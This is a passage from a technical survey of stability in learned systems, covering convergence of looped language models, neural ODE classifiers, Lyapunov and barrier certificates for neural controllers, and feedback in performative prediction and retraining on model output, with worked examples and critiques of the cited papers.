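
It does give a guarantee when R is bounded. Suppose a < 1 is the largest entry of Parcae's Ā and the combined length of B̄e + R(h, e) never exceeds c. Then, as in the earlier bound for persistent noise,

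‖hₜ‖ ≤ aᵗ‖h₀‖ + c/(1 − a).

R is bounded in the Parcae model once training has fixed the weights. The model's attention and feed-forward layers normalise their inputs, so their outputs cannot grow with the state. The state therefore stays bounded for any number of loops. The long-run bound can be very loose, however. It is 10c when a = 0.9 and 1,000c when a = 0.999.

If R is bounded, the condition is also close to necessary. When ρ(Ā) > 1, Ā stretches the state in some direction, and once the state is large enough, R cannot offset the stretching. Some starting states therefore grow without bound, as in the last row of the table. This may be why ρ(Ā) separated the successful runs from the failed ones so cleanly. However, boundedness does not imply convergence. In the third row, R never exceeds 3 in size, but the state never settles.

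In *Looped World Models*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) claim more than the condition supports. Their model uses the same constraint on Ā to predict how an environment responds to a sequence of actions. They call its state transitions "provably stable" for any number of predicted steps, but they give no bound on R. The model also has an outer loop. After the inner loops for one time step, a learned matrix C and further layers transform the state, and the result can become the starting state for the next time step. The constraint does not cover C. If Ā = 0.9 and the model runs eight inner loops, the linear part shrinks the old state to 43% of its size. If C then triples it, each time step multiplies the carried-over state by 1.29. Lu and colleagues add a separate training loss because intermediate states might be "spectrally stable yet semantically meaningless".

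### Measurements in trained models

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports ρ(Ā) for four trained models. It was 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2, each in a version converted into a looped model, and 0.24 for Huginn. All four values are well below 1, although nothing in the models' design forces them to be. A common random initialisation gives about 0.82 in a wide network, so such a model can start stable and remain so. The Huginn figure shows little, because Huginn normalises its state at every layer and its update does not have the form above.

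The measurements cover only the linear part, so Blayney and colleagues also ran looped models for 128 loops on 256 school math problems. The states of Huginn, the converted Llama and the Parcae model converged quickly for the vast majority of tokens. The states of Ouro, a looped model that does not re-inject its input, kept drifting. In the models that converged, each layer of the block reached its own fixed point, so the activations went through the same cycle in every loop.

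Blayney and colleagues tested the role of Ā more directly by replacing it with a single fixed number ρ in a small Parcae-style model and training copies with values from 0.25 to 1. Training used 8 loops on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 0.25, the size of the state and the perplexity stayed steady far beyond 16 loops, while with ρ = 1 the state kept growing and the perplexity rose. So although ρ(Ā) < 1 does not prove convergence, the size of Ā had a large effect on how this model behaved when run for more loops than it was trained on.

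They also found that comparing only the direction of the state between loops can wrongly indicate convergence. In randomly initialised networks without re-injected input, the direction barely changed from one loop to the next while the state's length grew without bound. For example, if the state has length 1,000 and each loop adds a vector of length 1, the direction turns by at most 0.06 degrees per loop.

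### A penalty on the full Jacobian

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the spectral radius test to the whole update, including R. The first experiments used small looped networks that add four-digit numbers. Networks that normalise activations only inside the block stayed accurate for somewhat more loops than they were trained with, but their states kept growing and their accuracy eventually collapsed. In networks that normalise the state itself, the states stayed bounded but settled at values that gave wrong sums. Penalising the distance between successive states made little difference to either kind of network.

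The STARS training method adds an estimate of ρ(J)² to the loss, where J is the Jacobian of one loop, and varies the number of loops at random. With STARS, the addition network's states converged to a fixed point, and its accuracy was 100% at every depth tested. The penalty's weight had to stay small because larger weights prevented the network from learning addition properly.

Results on harder problems were mixed. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter model Ouro on 400,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks.

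| Loops | Ouro before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | STARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 64.52 | 65.25 | 66.90 |
| 4 | 67.41 | 70.46 | 74.18 |
| 8 | 55.09 | 52.97 | 65.55 |

The numbers are average accuracies in per cent. STARS gives the best result at each depth and roughly halves the drop in accuracy between 4 and 8 loops, from 17.5 points to 8.6, but training takes about twice as much computation as plain fine-tuning. The remaining drop implies that many states must still have been changing after the fourth loop, since further loops would not change the answers if the states had converged. These states may have been approaching stable fixed points that give worse answers, or no fixed point at all. Eight loops was also within the range used in STARS training, where the loop counts were random, with a median of about 5.5 and a maximum of 16.

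The penalty in STARS cannot establish the "rigorous stability" mentioned in the abstract, because its estimate of ρ(J) can be far too low. STARS starts from a random unit vector v, refines it with one step of power iteration, and uses the length of Jv as the estimate. Suppose the state has a million entries and J is symmetric, with one eigenvalue of 2 and the other 999,999 equal to 0.1. A typical random v has only a millionth of its squared length along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The refinement raises that share to about 0.04%, and the estimate is 0.11. Two more steps would raise the estimate to 1.98, close to the true value of 2.

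The published pseudocode leaves out the refinement when the number of steps is set to one, and the estimate is then 0.10. The penalty in that case is ‖Jv‖² for a random unit vector v in n dimensions, and its average is ‖J‖_F²/n. This is the deep equilibrium penalty of 2021 divided by the size of the state, although Yang and colleagues propose their method as an alternative because they consider a penalty on the norm too restrictive. The noise in single estimates does average out across a batch, as they argue, but the average depends on the Frobenius norm rather than the spectral radius. In the example, the unstable direction contributes only 0.04% of the penalty. The average penalty would have to fall below one millionth to guarantee ρ(J) < 1, and here it is 0.01.

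STARS also evaluates J at the state the loop has reached, because finding the fixed point during training would take too much computation. The Jacobian at that state can differ greatly from the one at the fixed point. In the loop h → tanh(2h), the slope is 1.98 at h = 0.05 but only 0.17 at the stable fixed point 0.957, so the penalty would penalize a loop that already converges well. The penalty can also miss divergence. Along the escaping trajectory of the three-dimensional counterexample described earlier, even a perfect estimate of the spectral radius would be ½ at every state.

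The penalty may still be useful as a training aid. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty and the random loop counts each slowed the loss of accuracy when used alone, and generally slowed it more when combined.

### Stable loops can forget the question

A loop can have a stable fixed point and still be useless, because its final state may not depend on the input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) studies when this happens. Suppose the input x only sets the starting state, h₀ = x, and the loop then applies hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ). By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the final state to the input is a product of Jacobians, one per loop. If the state converges to a fixed point where the Jacobian has spectral radius ρ < 1, this product shrinks to zero geometrically. For example, the loop h → 0.5h converges to 0 for every input.

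Re-injecting the input at every loop removes the problem. With hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, x), the fixed point itself can move with the input, and its sensitivity is

dh*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂x.

The loop h → 0.5h + x is exactly as stable as h → 0.5h, but it converges to 2x, which preserves the input. The effect of the starting state still fades, which is desirable here because models such as Huginn start from random noise. Reservoir networks with the echo state property also preserve information about the input while the effect of their starting state fades.

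A loop that does not re-inject its input can still keep some information if it has several stable fixed points. The loop h → tanh(2h) keeps the sign of its starting value but loses the size. Labovich proves that, for almost every setting of the weights, the fixed points of such a loop are isolated, so the input can only select one from a fixed list. Labovich concludes that such networks depend on their input extremely weakly.

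The list of stable fixed points can be very long, though. A loop that applies tanh(2h) separately to each of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, enough to store 100 bits. A stronger objection is that such a loop is hard to train. A small change to the input almost never changes which fixed point the loop reaches, so gradients carry almost no information about how to reach a better one.

Labovich trained small looped networks on chess puzzles, sudoku and prefix sums (running totals over a string of bits). On the harder test problems, the best network with re-injected input beat the best one without it on all three tasks. The difference was clearest on prefix sums, where the networks trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on 512-bit strings. Every network without re-injection scored zero, while the best networks with it solved the task. A longer string gives a state with more entries and therefore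 a different list of fixed points, so selections learned on short strings don't carry over.

Re-injection alone did not make the loops reliably stable. Normalising the state after each loop helped, and the best normalised looped model beat the best unnormalised one by 13 points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. In the sudoku networks Labovich examined, the spectral radius ρ of the full Jacobian was below 1 at every state the loop converged to. Leaving the normalisation out of the calculation raised ρ substantially. But Labovich describes the stability conditions as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and notes that they do not show how large the region of attraction is.

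The proof concerns what happens after many loops. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* that a model without re-injection can work well over a few loops. They trained pairs of 730-million-parameter models that differed only in whether they re-injected the input. With eight loops, re-injection raised the score on a set of varied reasoning tasks from 48.3 to 54.9 and on a programming test from 28.7 to 34.2. It lowered the scores on two mathematics tests, from 32.8 to 29.2 and from 62.0 to 59.5. Ouro has no re-injection, but its states do not converge, so the result about forgetting does not apply to it.

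### Stable wrong answers

A fixed point can depend on the input and still encode the wrong answer. For example, the loop h → 0.5h + 0.5g(x) converges to g(x), and its Jacobian with respect to h is 0.5 whether or not g(x) is correct, so the spectral radius can't be used to check the answer.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that a hierarchical reasoning model, a looped network for puzzles, had two attracting states on one problem, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. When the researchers started the model near the correct state, it converged within one or two steps. When they started it nearer the wrong state, it stayed there for a long time, in some cases forever. In its ordinary run, the model reached the wrong state first, stayed there for a while, and later jumped to the correct one. Stopping the loop as soon as it seemed to settle would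 have given the wrong answer.

*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls wrong states where the loop can settle spurious fixed points, and trains its model to make correct solutions attracting. Extra loops can correct an error only if the wrong state is unstable. If the correct and wrong states are both stable, the outcome depends on where the loop starts, and a stronger stability penalty might make the wrong state harder to leave.

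Rules for stopping a loop early have the same weakness because, as Le and colleagues point out, a confident or stable prediction may be wrong. Some rules do not even detect stability. One stops when two successive updates are nearly equal, which also happens when the state drifts at constant speed.

### Stabilised neural ODE classifiers

Discarding most of the input is useful in classification, because the output only needs to preserve the class. Classifiers built on neural ODEs use this idea, replacing repeated layers with continuous-time dynamics. The image sets the starting state, a numerical solver integrates dh/dt = f(h) for a fixed time, and a final layer predicts the class. If each class has its own stable equilibrium, the effects of small changes to the image should die out before the final layer.

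Qiyu Kang, Yang Song and co-authors trained such a classifier in 2021 to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause a mistake. Their training penalties push each diagonal entry of the Jacobian to be negative and larger in size than the other entries of its row combined. When this condition holds at an equilibrium, every eigenvalue has a negative real part, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

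An attacker can succeed by moving the starting state into another region of attraction, without making the equilibrium unstable. The equation dh/dt = h − h³ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, both with eigenvalue −2, and the boundary between their regions is at 0. A starting state of 0.05 leads to 1, but changing it by −0.1 gives −0.05, which leads to −1. Certifying robustness would require a lower bound on the distance from each image to the boundary, which the eigenvalues at the equilibrium do not provide.

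Experiments can also exaggerate the robustness of these models. Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so a defence can appear strong only because its gradients are misleading. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner called this effect obfuscated gradients and broke several published defences that relied on it.

In 2020, Yifei Huang, Yaodong Yu and co-authors tested a neural ODE classifier that they had stabilised. A network with one stabilised block and no adversarial training classified 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a standard gradient attack, compared with 45% for a similar network trained to resist attacks. But the solver chose its step sizes adaptively, which distorted the gradients that the attack relied on. This distortion did not protect the network against two other attacks, one with a more reliable loss function and one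 that used no gradients. The researchers concluded that the robustness came mainly from the solver's obfuscated gradients, even though they had proved the underlying equation stable.

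## Lyapunov certificates for learned controllers

A guarantee for a learned controller must cover a whole region of starting states. No general formula gives a Lyapunov function V for a closed loop that contains a neural network, so the usual approach is to train V as a second network and then prove that V meets the conditions of Lyapunov's theorem.

### Training the controller and V together

Take the machine from the first section, xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, with the controller u = −wx. Suppose its motor is weak, so the controller cuts u off at ±1. With V = x², a suitable training loss at a sampled state x is

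max(0, V(F(x)) − (1 − m)V(x)),

where F is the closed loop and m is a small margin. The loss is zero wherever V shrinks by at least the fraction m. With w = 0.1, the state 3 moves to 3.3 and V rises from 9 to 10.89, so gradient descent on the loss raises w. Without the margin, training could stop at w = 0.2, where the closed loop multiplies x by exactly 1 and V stays constant.

Zero loss on the samples does not rule out violations between them, so the standard method alternates between training and searching:

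1. Train the controller and V on sampled states until the loss is close to zero.
2. Search for violations by gradient ascent, starting from many random states.
3. Add the violating states to the training set and train again.
4. When the search comes up empty, run a verifier over the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, go back to step 3.

Training from random weights often fails because a random controller may make the closed loop unstable. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train the controller to imitate a good linear controller, then train V for that controller, and finally train both together.

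The controller must also hold the machine still at the target, or there is no fixed point to certify. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) build this into the controller's formula in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They point out that two earlier methods, including an influential one by Ya-Chien Chang and co-authors (2019), got this wrong, which makes those methods' convergence guarantees unsound. Verifiers usually skip a small neighbourhood of the target, so they can miss such an error.

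### Checking every state in a region

Suppose training ends with w = 1. For x between 1 and 4, the motor is at its limit, so the closed loop maps x to 1.2x − 1, and the verifier has to prove that (1.2x − 1)² − x² is negative throughout this range.

Most earlier work on continuous-time systems used dReal, an SMT solver. Given the constraints that x is in the region and V does not fall, dReal either proves that no state satisfies them or returns a small box of states that satisfy a slightly relaxed version, which can be a false alarm. It bounds formulas with interval arithmetic. For (x − 0.2)² − x² with x in [1, 4], the first square is at most 14.44 and the second is at least 1, so the upper bound on the difference is 13.44. This bound is too loose to show that the difference is negative, because it combines the first square at x = 4 with the second at x = 1. Cutting the interval into 16 equal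 pieces makes the upper bound negative on every piece.

The verifier α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation, which encloses each operation between two linear functions of the input, so terms that rise together largely cancel. In the example, a chord above the first square and a tangent below the second prove the claim with 2 pieces instead of 16. If every axis had to be split into the same number of pieces, verifying a 12-dimensional drone would require 4,096 boxes instead of about 280 trillion. Real systems are harder, partly because linear functions bound products poorly and the continuous-time decrease condition ∇V·f < 0 contains many products.

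If V is a ReLU network, it is linear on each of finitely many pieces. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the pieces and checks them in parallel. V takes its lowest value on each piece at a corner, so the verifier only has to check that V is positive at the corners. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so the verifier only has to bound the equations of motion.

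The earlier system, dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, has no polynomial Lyapunov function. One candidate that is not a polynomial is V = |x| + |y|, which is linear on each quadrant. Where x and y are both positive, dV/dt = xy − x − y. This is negative when both are below 2, but it equals 3 at (3, 3), so that state would go back into training as a counterexample.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere is co-NP-complete, so no verifier can decide this in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP.

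### The largest certifiable level set

The certificate covers only level sets of V that fit inside the verified region. In the motor example, V = x² falls for |x| < 5, but the motor is too weak beyond that range, so the certificate covers every level of V below 25.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, define the largest certifiable level as the supremum of the values c for which V decreases at every nonzero state with V(x) ≤ c. They train V to enlarge the corresponding level set directly. Their formula omits the condition that the level set must also stay clear of the edge of the domain, where trajectories could otherwise escape.

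The same gap affects Hyperlyve, which checks the conditions on a given box and concludes that the system is stable throughout it. For the system just described, one of its test boxes has x and y between −10 and 10, and the trajectory from (10, 10) leaves that box at once. The trajectory does converge, but the checks inside the box don't prove that, so it is misleading to compare the box's volume with that of the level sets other methods certify.

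In discrete time, a trajectory can jump past the boundary of the verified box in a single step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the smallest value of V on a frame around the box, wide enough to contain every one-step exit. A trajectory that starts in the box with V below that value can't leave it.

### Trouble near the fixed point

Close to the target, V and its decrease both shrink as the square of the distance. At a distance of 10⁻⁴, the decrease is around 10⁻⁸, which can be smaller than a solver's tolerance. A trained V may also have its minimum slightly off target. For example, if dx/dt = −x and V = (x − 0.01)², V rises as x moves from 0.01 toward the target at 0.

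Most verifiers therefore skip a neighbourhood of the target. Yarbrough and colleagues skip a ball of radius 10⁻⁶ and report that competing tools skip radii between 10⁻⁴ and 0.1. Such a proof shows at most that trajectories reach the neighbourhood. Li and colleagues skip a small level set instead of a ball, which lets them prove that trajectories enter the set and never leave.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use a separate argument for states close to the target. They choose the quadratic part of V so that, near the target, V matches a solution of the Lyapunov equation for the linearised system. They then bound the remaining terms to find a ball around the target in which V is guaranteed to decrease, so dReal checks only the states outside it.

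### Results from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues train V to approximate the function from Zubov's theorem, which marks the true edge of the region of attraction. They use the version

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral runs over the whole future trajectory from x. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with a = 1 and p = 2, this is x²/(2 − x²), which reaches 1 at x = ±1, the true edge. Because V then estimates where the edge is, they can draw training states from both sides of it. Random sampling fails for a cart balancing a pole, since the region fills less than 1% of the training box.

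After this first stage, all sampled trajectories of the cart and pole converged, but no run passed verification. After a second stage of training on counterexamples, every run passed. So a controller may work well before it can be certified.

On two-dimensional problems, the certified regions were 2.3 to 6 times as large as the best earlier ones. For the cart and pole, the region's volume was 306, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier one. The paper highlights a 150,000-fold gain for a planar drone, but that region was checked only by a search for counterexamples, which found none.

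| System | State dimension | Verifier | What it established | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | α,β-CROWN | trajectories reach a small level set | 4 seconds (dReal: 11 hours) |
| Cart and pole | 4 | α,β-CROWN | trajectories reach a small level set | 21 hours |
| Planar drone | 6 | α,β-CROWN | trajectories never leave one level set | 58 hours |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Hyperlyve | V meets the conditions on a box | 143 seconds |
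| Epidemic model | 10 | Hyperlyve | V meets the conditions on a box | 3 seconds |

Li and colleagues have no proof of stability for a 12-dimensional drone. All of the million trajectories they sampled converged, but when they searched longer, they often still found states where the Lyapunov function V did not decrease.

Computation time depends on more than dimension. The epidemic model has simple equations and no controller, and its V has 107 pieces. The arm's controller has four layers of 64 units, and its V has about 3,000 pieces. Including training, the arm took 53 minutes and the epidemic model took 77 seconds. When Yarbrough and colleagues gave the arm's finished V to α,β-CROWN, the verifier reached their one-hour limit.

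Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested how much the form of V matters. Their best network has the form V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G stretches every distance by a factor between two positive constants μ and ν. V then lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖², so only the decrease condition needs checking. On a pendulum, this V certified an average area of 821, compared with 324 for a plain quadratic and 194 for an ordinary network. On a steering task, the quadratic certified a larger area, 56 against 24. Runs with the structured network averaged under five minutes. However, both systems have only two dimensions, and the pendulum's motor could exert about eight times the torque of gravity.

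### Letting V rise for a while

Reinforcement learning often produces a value function along with the policy. The value function estimates future discounted cost, so it is a natural candidate for the Lyapunov function V. With discounting, however, the policy may not stabilise the system, and the value function may not be a valid Lyapunov function. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) give an example in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, using the system xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ with cost x² + u² per step. The policy that minimises discounted cost stabilises this system only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.3, that policy makes x grow by 8% per step.

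Long and colleagues add a correction network to the value function and relax the decrease condition. A weighted average of V over the next M steps must be below its present value:

(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x₀),

where the weights σᵢ are nonnegative and average at least 1. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.8), the squared length fails the ordinary condition. It meets this one with M = 11 and all the weight on the last step, because eleven steps shrink every vector by at least 14%.

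For the scalar machine, their matrix inequalities prove stability for γ above 0.81 with M = 1 and above 0.62 with M = 2. The gap between these thresholds and 1/3 comes from the inequalities. The paper presents it as a limitation of classical Lyapunov analysis, but x² falls at every step exactly when this closed loop is stable.

They also tested policies that swing a pendulum or a pole on a cart upright. The relaxed condition held at all 10,000 random test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart. But for the pendulum, the condition cannot hold at every state if the policy varies continuously with the state. The angle makes the state space a cylinder, and a loop of starting states around the cylinder stays wrapped around it as the pendulum moves. The loop can't shrink into a small neighbourhood of the upright position, so at least one starting state must fail to converge. The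 states that violate the condition presumably fill a region so thin that none of the 10,000 samples landed in it.

When Long and colleagues train the controller and V together, they verify the result with α,β-CROWN. Raising M from 1 to 3 increased the certified volume from 43 to 90 for a pendulum, but by only about 10% for a steering task and for a six-dimensional planar drone. Verification also took longer. With M above 1, trajectories can leave the certified level set for a few steps before they converge, so they could reach any hazard just outside it.

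### Proof, sampling and training loss

Results described as Lyapunov guarantees vary widely in strength. Li and colleagues prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold over a whole region for the cart-pole system. Other papers test the conditions on random states and give a statistical bound. Some use the conditions only to guide training or choose actions.

In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) check the certificate conditions statistically. After training, they draw fresh random states and record the worst violation at each. They then use conformal prediction to turn these scores into a bound on the probability that another random state violates a condition. For example, if 10,000 independent random states all pass, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 0.05% of states violate the condition.

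That bounds the share of states, but accidents happen along trajectories. In a workspace one metre on each side, a ball of radius 3 cm around the target fills about 0.01% of the volume. A test with 10,000 random states has about a one-in-three chance of placing none in the ball, yet every trajectory that reaches the target enters it.

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) instead estimates the largest value of dV/dt over the region. It takes the maxima of many batches of samples, fits an extreme-value distribution to them and estimates the distribution's upper endpoint from the fit. It accepts the region if a confidence limit for that endpoint is below zero. On the Van der Pol oscillator, this certified 83% of the true region of attraction, while an exact algebraic method using the same V certified 95%. Zanotta and colleagues call the certificate conditional because it assumes that the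 sampler has explored the region well enough, which finite runs generally cannot confirm.

SCORE also accepted a 500-dimensional system, but that system is linear, so its eigenvalues determine its stability exactly. The extrapolation is also sensitive to small errors in this many dimensions. The fitted distribution has location μ, scale σ and shape ξ, and its upper endpoint is μ − σ/ξ. By the paper's theorem, ξ is −2/500 = −0.004 for an ordinary peak, which puts the endpoint 250σ above μ. An error of 0.004 in ξ can halve that distance or make it infinite.

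Bilal Hejase and Umit Ozguner (2023) used a learned Lyapunov condition as a penalty when training a driving policy. In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, Han, Kim and Lee (2026) use such a condition to choose among trajectories that a pretrained agent generates with a learned model of its environment. The chosen segments then serve as a prompt for the agent. In simulated benchmarks, this method cut costs and failures by up to half.

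Han and colleagues also describe the resulting set of states as invariant, but their conditions don't ensure that. Their starting function, G, must be at least γ times its expected value at the next step, with γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, expected G can grow by about 1% per step, or 2.7-fold in 100 steps. G also measures how well the data cover a state, so it favours familiar states, which are safe only if the states in the data are safe.

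### Barrier functions

A robot can hit an obstacle on the way to its target even when convergence has been proved over a whole region. Suppose a robot follows dx/dt = −x, so that it moves straight towards a target at the origin, and an obstacle fills the disc of radius 0.3 around (1, 1). The Lyapunov function V = ‖x‖² decreases along every path, but the path from (2, 2) passes through the centre of the obstacle.

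A barrier function B certifies avoidance. Binny and colleagues require three things, with the opposite sign convention to the LLM2Cert example:

- B ≤ 0 at every permitted start.
- B > 0 at every unsafe state.
- dB/dt ≤ 0 wherever |B| ≤ ε, for some ε > 0.

A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 can then never reach an unsafe state. Checking dB/dt only where B = 0 is not enough. For dx/dt = 1 and B = x³, dB/dt is zero at x = 0, but trajectories cross from negative to positive B.

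For the robot, B = x₂ − 0.5 proves that every start at height 0.5 or lower avoids the obstacle, including (2, 0). No level set of V proves this for (2, 0), because any level set that contains that point also contains the obstacle.

Binny and colleagues learn a robot's motion from human demonstrations, some of which may be unsafe, and jointly train networks for the motion, the Lyapunov function V and the barrier function B. The barrier covers only fixed obstacles listed as unsafe, so it does not protect against a person who walks into the workspace.

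### What the proof assumes about the machine

All these proofs apply to a model of the system. In the motor example, V = x² certifies every start with |x| < 5. If the real coefficient is 1.25 instead of 1.2, a model error of 4%, the motor can hold the machine only for |x| < 4. From a start of 4.5, which the certificate covers, the next states are 4.63, 4.78 and 4.98, and the state keeps growing.

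The proof also assumes that the controller receives the current state. If the reading is one step old, the closed loop near 0 becomes xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − xₜ₋₁. Both eigenvalues then have absolute value 1, and the state oscillates forever. In 2024, Lujie Yang and co-authors extended neural certificates to controllers that receive only sensor outputs, by including the state estimator's error in the certified state.

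Disturbances shrink the certified region. A constant push of 0.1 away from the target reduces the range from 5 to 4.5. With Gaussian noise of constant strength, no bounded region can hold the state forever. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) prove a probabilistic guarantee in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*. If V falls on average at every state with V < c except the fixed point, a trajectory from x₀ stays in that set and converges with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. If V(x₀) = c/10, that probability is at least 90%. They give conditions that dReal can check, but they assume that the noise vanishes at the fixed point, which excludes cases such as a gust of wind hitting a hovering drone.

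### Learning while the model is uncertain

Felix Berkenkamp and co-authors showed in 2017 how to certify a controller while still learning how the machine behaves. Suppose the coefficient in the motor example is known only to lie between 1 and 1.5. Even if it is 1.5, the motor can hold the machine for |x| < 2, so experiments inside that range are safe. If those experiments narrow the coefficient to between 1.15 and 1.25, the certified range grows to |x| < 4, and the next experiments can use the wider range.

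Their method does this for unknown functions. It models the unknown part of the motion with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an error bar at every state and action. It checks on a fine grid of states that V falls even at the pessimistic end of the error bars, with a margin for the states between grid points. Among the actions that are sure to keep the state in the certified level set, it then tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. In simulation, the method trained a neural network to balance a pendulum without ever letting it fall.

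Long and colleagues note that the guarantee holds with high probability. It also depends on assumptions about how smooth the real motion is, just as the example depends on the coefficient lying in the initial interval from 1 to 1.5. If the true coefficient were 1.6, outside that interval, an experiment at 1.9 would already lose control of the machine.

Berkenkamp's method takes V as given, and the level sets of V may fit the true region of attraction badly. In 2018 Spencer Richards, Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause made V a neural network that is positive by construction. They simulated trajectories from just outside the current level set, checked which ones converged, and trained V so that its level set would include the starting points of those that did.

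The check still relies on a grid and a bound on how quickly the decrease in V can vary between states. If the decrease can vary by up to 10 per unit of distance and V falls by 0.05 at a grid point, the check guarantees a decrease only at states within 0.005 of that point. A unit square then needs 10,000 grid points, and a six-dimensional unit cube needs 10¹².

Ruikun Zhou and co-authors (2022) avoided the grid by modelling the motion with a neural network and verifying V with an SMT solver. The proof must allow for the model's error. If the predicted velocity can be wrong by up to e and the gradient of V has length at most g, V must decrease faster than g × e under the model. V's rate of decrease approaches zero near the target, so unless the error also vanishes there, the proof shows convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target. Similarly, a Lyapunov condition that holds on imagined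 trajectories like those of Han and colleagues would carry over to the real robot only with a bound on the learned model's error.

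## Feedback outside the network: retraining on model output and errors passed between agents

A certificate for a learned controller treats the controller as fixed while the machine moves. Once a model is in use, it can change the data its developer uses to train the next version, and its output can become another model's input. Both feedback loops pass through people, documents or other models, so analysts can only estimate their update maps from measurements and assumptions.

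### When predictions change the data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study what happens when a developer keeps retraining under such feedback. Let D(θ) be the data distribution that results from deploying a model with weights θ. In each round, the developer chooses the weights θₜ₊₁ that minimise the average loss on data from D(θₜ). At a fixed point, which they call performatively stable, retraining returns the same model.

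Their convergence theorem uses three constants:

- The data distribution moves by at most ε per unit change in the weights. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes by at most β per unit change in the data or the weights.
- The loss has curvature of at least γ > 0 in every direction of the weights.

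If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point. When the deployed weights change by a distance d, the data move by at most εd, so the average gradient moves by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimiser moves by at most βεd/γ. Retraining is therefore a contraction with factor εβ/γ < 1. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that convergence then follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem.

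*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the three premises fails. Suppose an app forecasts the share θ of drivers who will use a tunnel, and drivers avoid predicted traffic so that the actual share is 1 − θ. The app minimises squared error by using the latest actual share as its next forecast. In this example ε, β and γ (for half the squared error) all equal 1, so the condition narrowly fails. If the first forecast is 1, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

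Without strong convexity, repeated retraining can cycle even when the data respond only slightly to the model. Suppose the loss is −zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data are z = −εθ. At θ = 1, the data are −ε, so retraining gives θ = −1. The data are then ε, and retraining gives θ = 1 again. This happens for any ε > 0.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on a mixture of data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. If the tunnel app averages the last two observed shares, its forecasts are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.44, and they eventually settle at 0.5.

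Ordinary neural networks don't satisfy the curvature premise, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) removes the need for convexity in the weights by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights.

A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest loss after deployment. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature x is 1 or −1, the model predicts an outcome with probability ½ + θx, and the outcome's true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)x. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ and converges to μ/(1 − ε), but the loss after deployment is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε).

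With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable model has θ = 0.27. For x = 1 it predicts 77%, and the outcome occurs 77% of the time. The model with the lowest loss has θ = 0.4 and predicts 90%, but the outcome occurs only 80% of the time. Its loss is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because its more extreme predictions make people's outcomes easier to predict. A developer who minimised loss after deployment would therefore choose the model that is less accurate in its probabilities and influences people more. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models are close when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data change too quickly.

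### Generative models trained on their own output

The feedback is more direct for a model that generates text or images, since its output can end up in its successor's training set. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) analyses a loop in which every generation trains on the same real data plus λ synthetic examples per real one. Each generation starts from the previous weights and moves to the nearest local optimum.

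Let θ* be the weights that best fit an unlimited amount of real data. They are a fixed point for every λ. By definition they give the real data the highest average log-likelihood, and no distribution fits samples from the model at θ* better than that model itself. Bertrand and colleagues show that θ* is asymptotically stable, with unlimited samples, if

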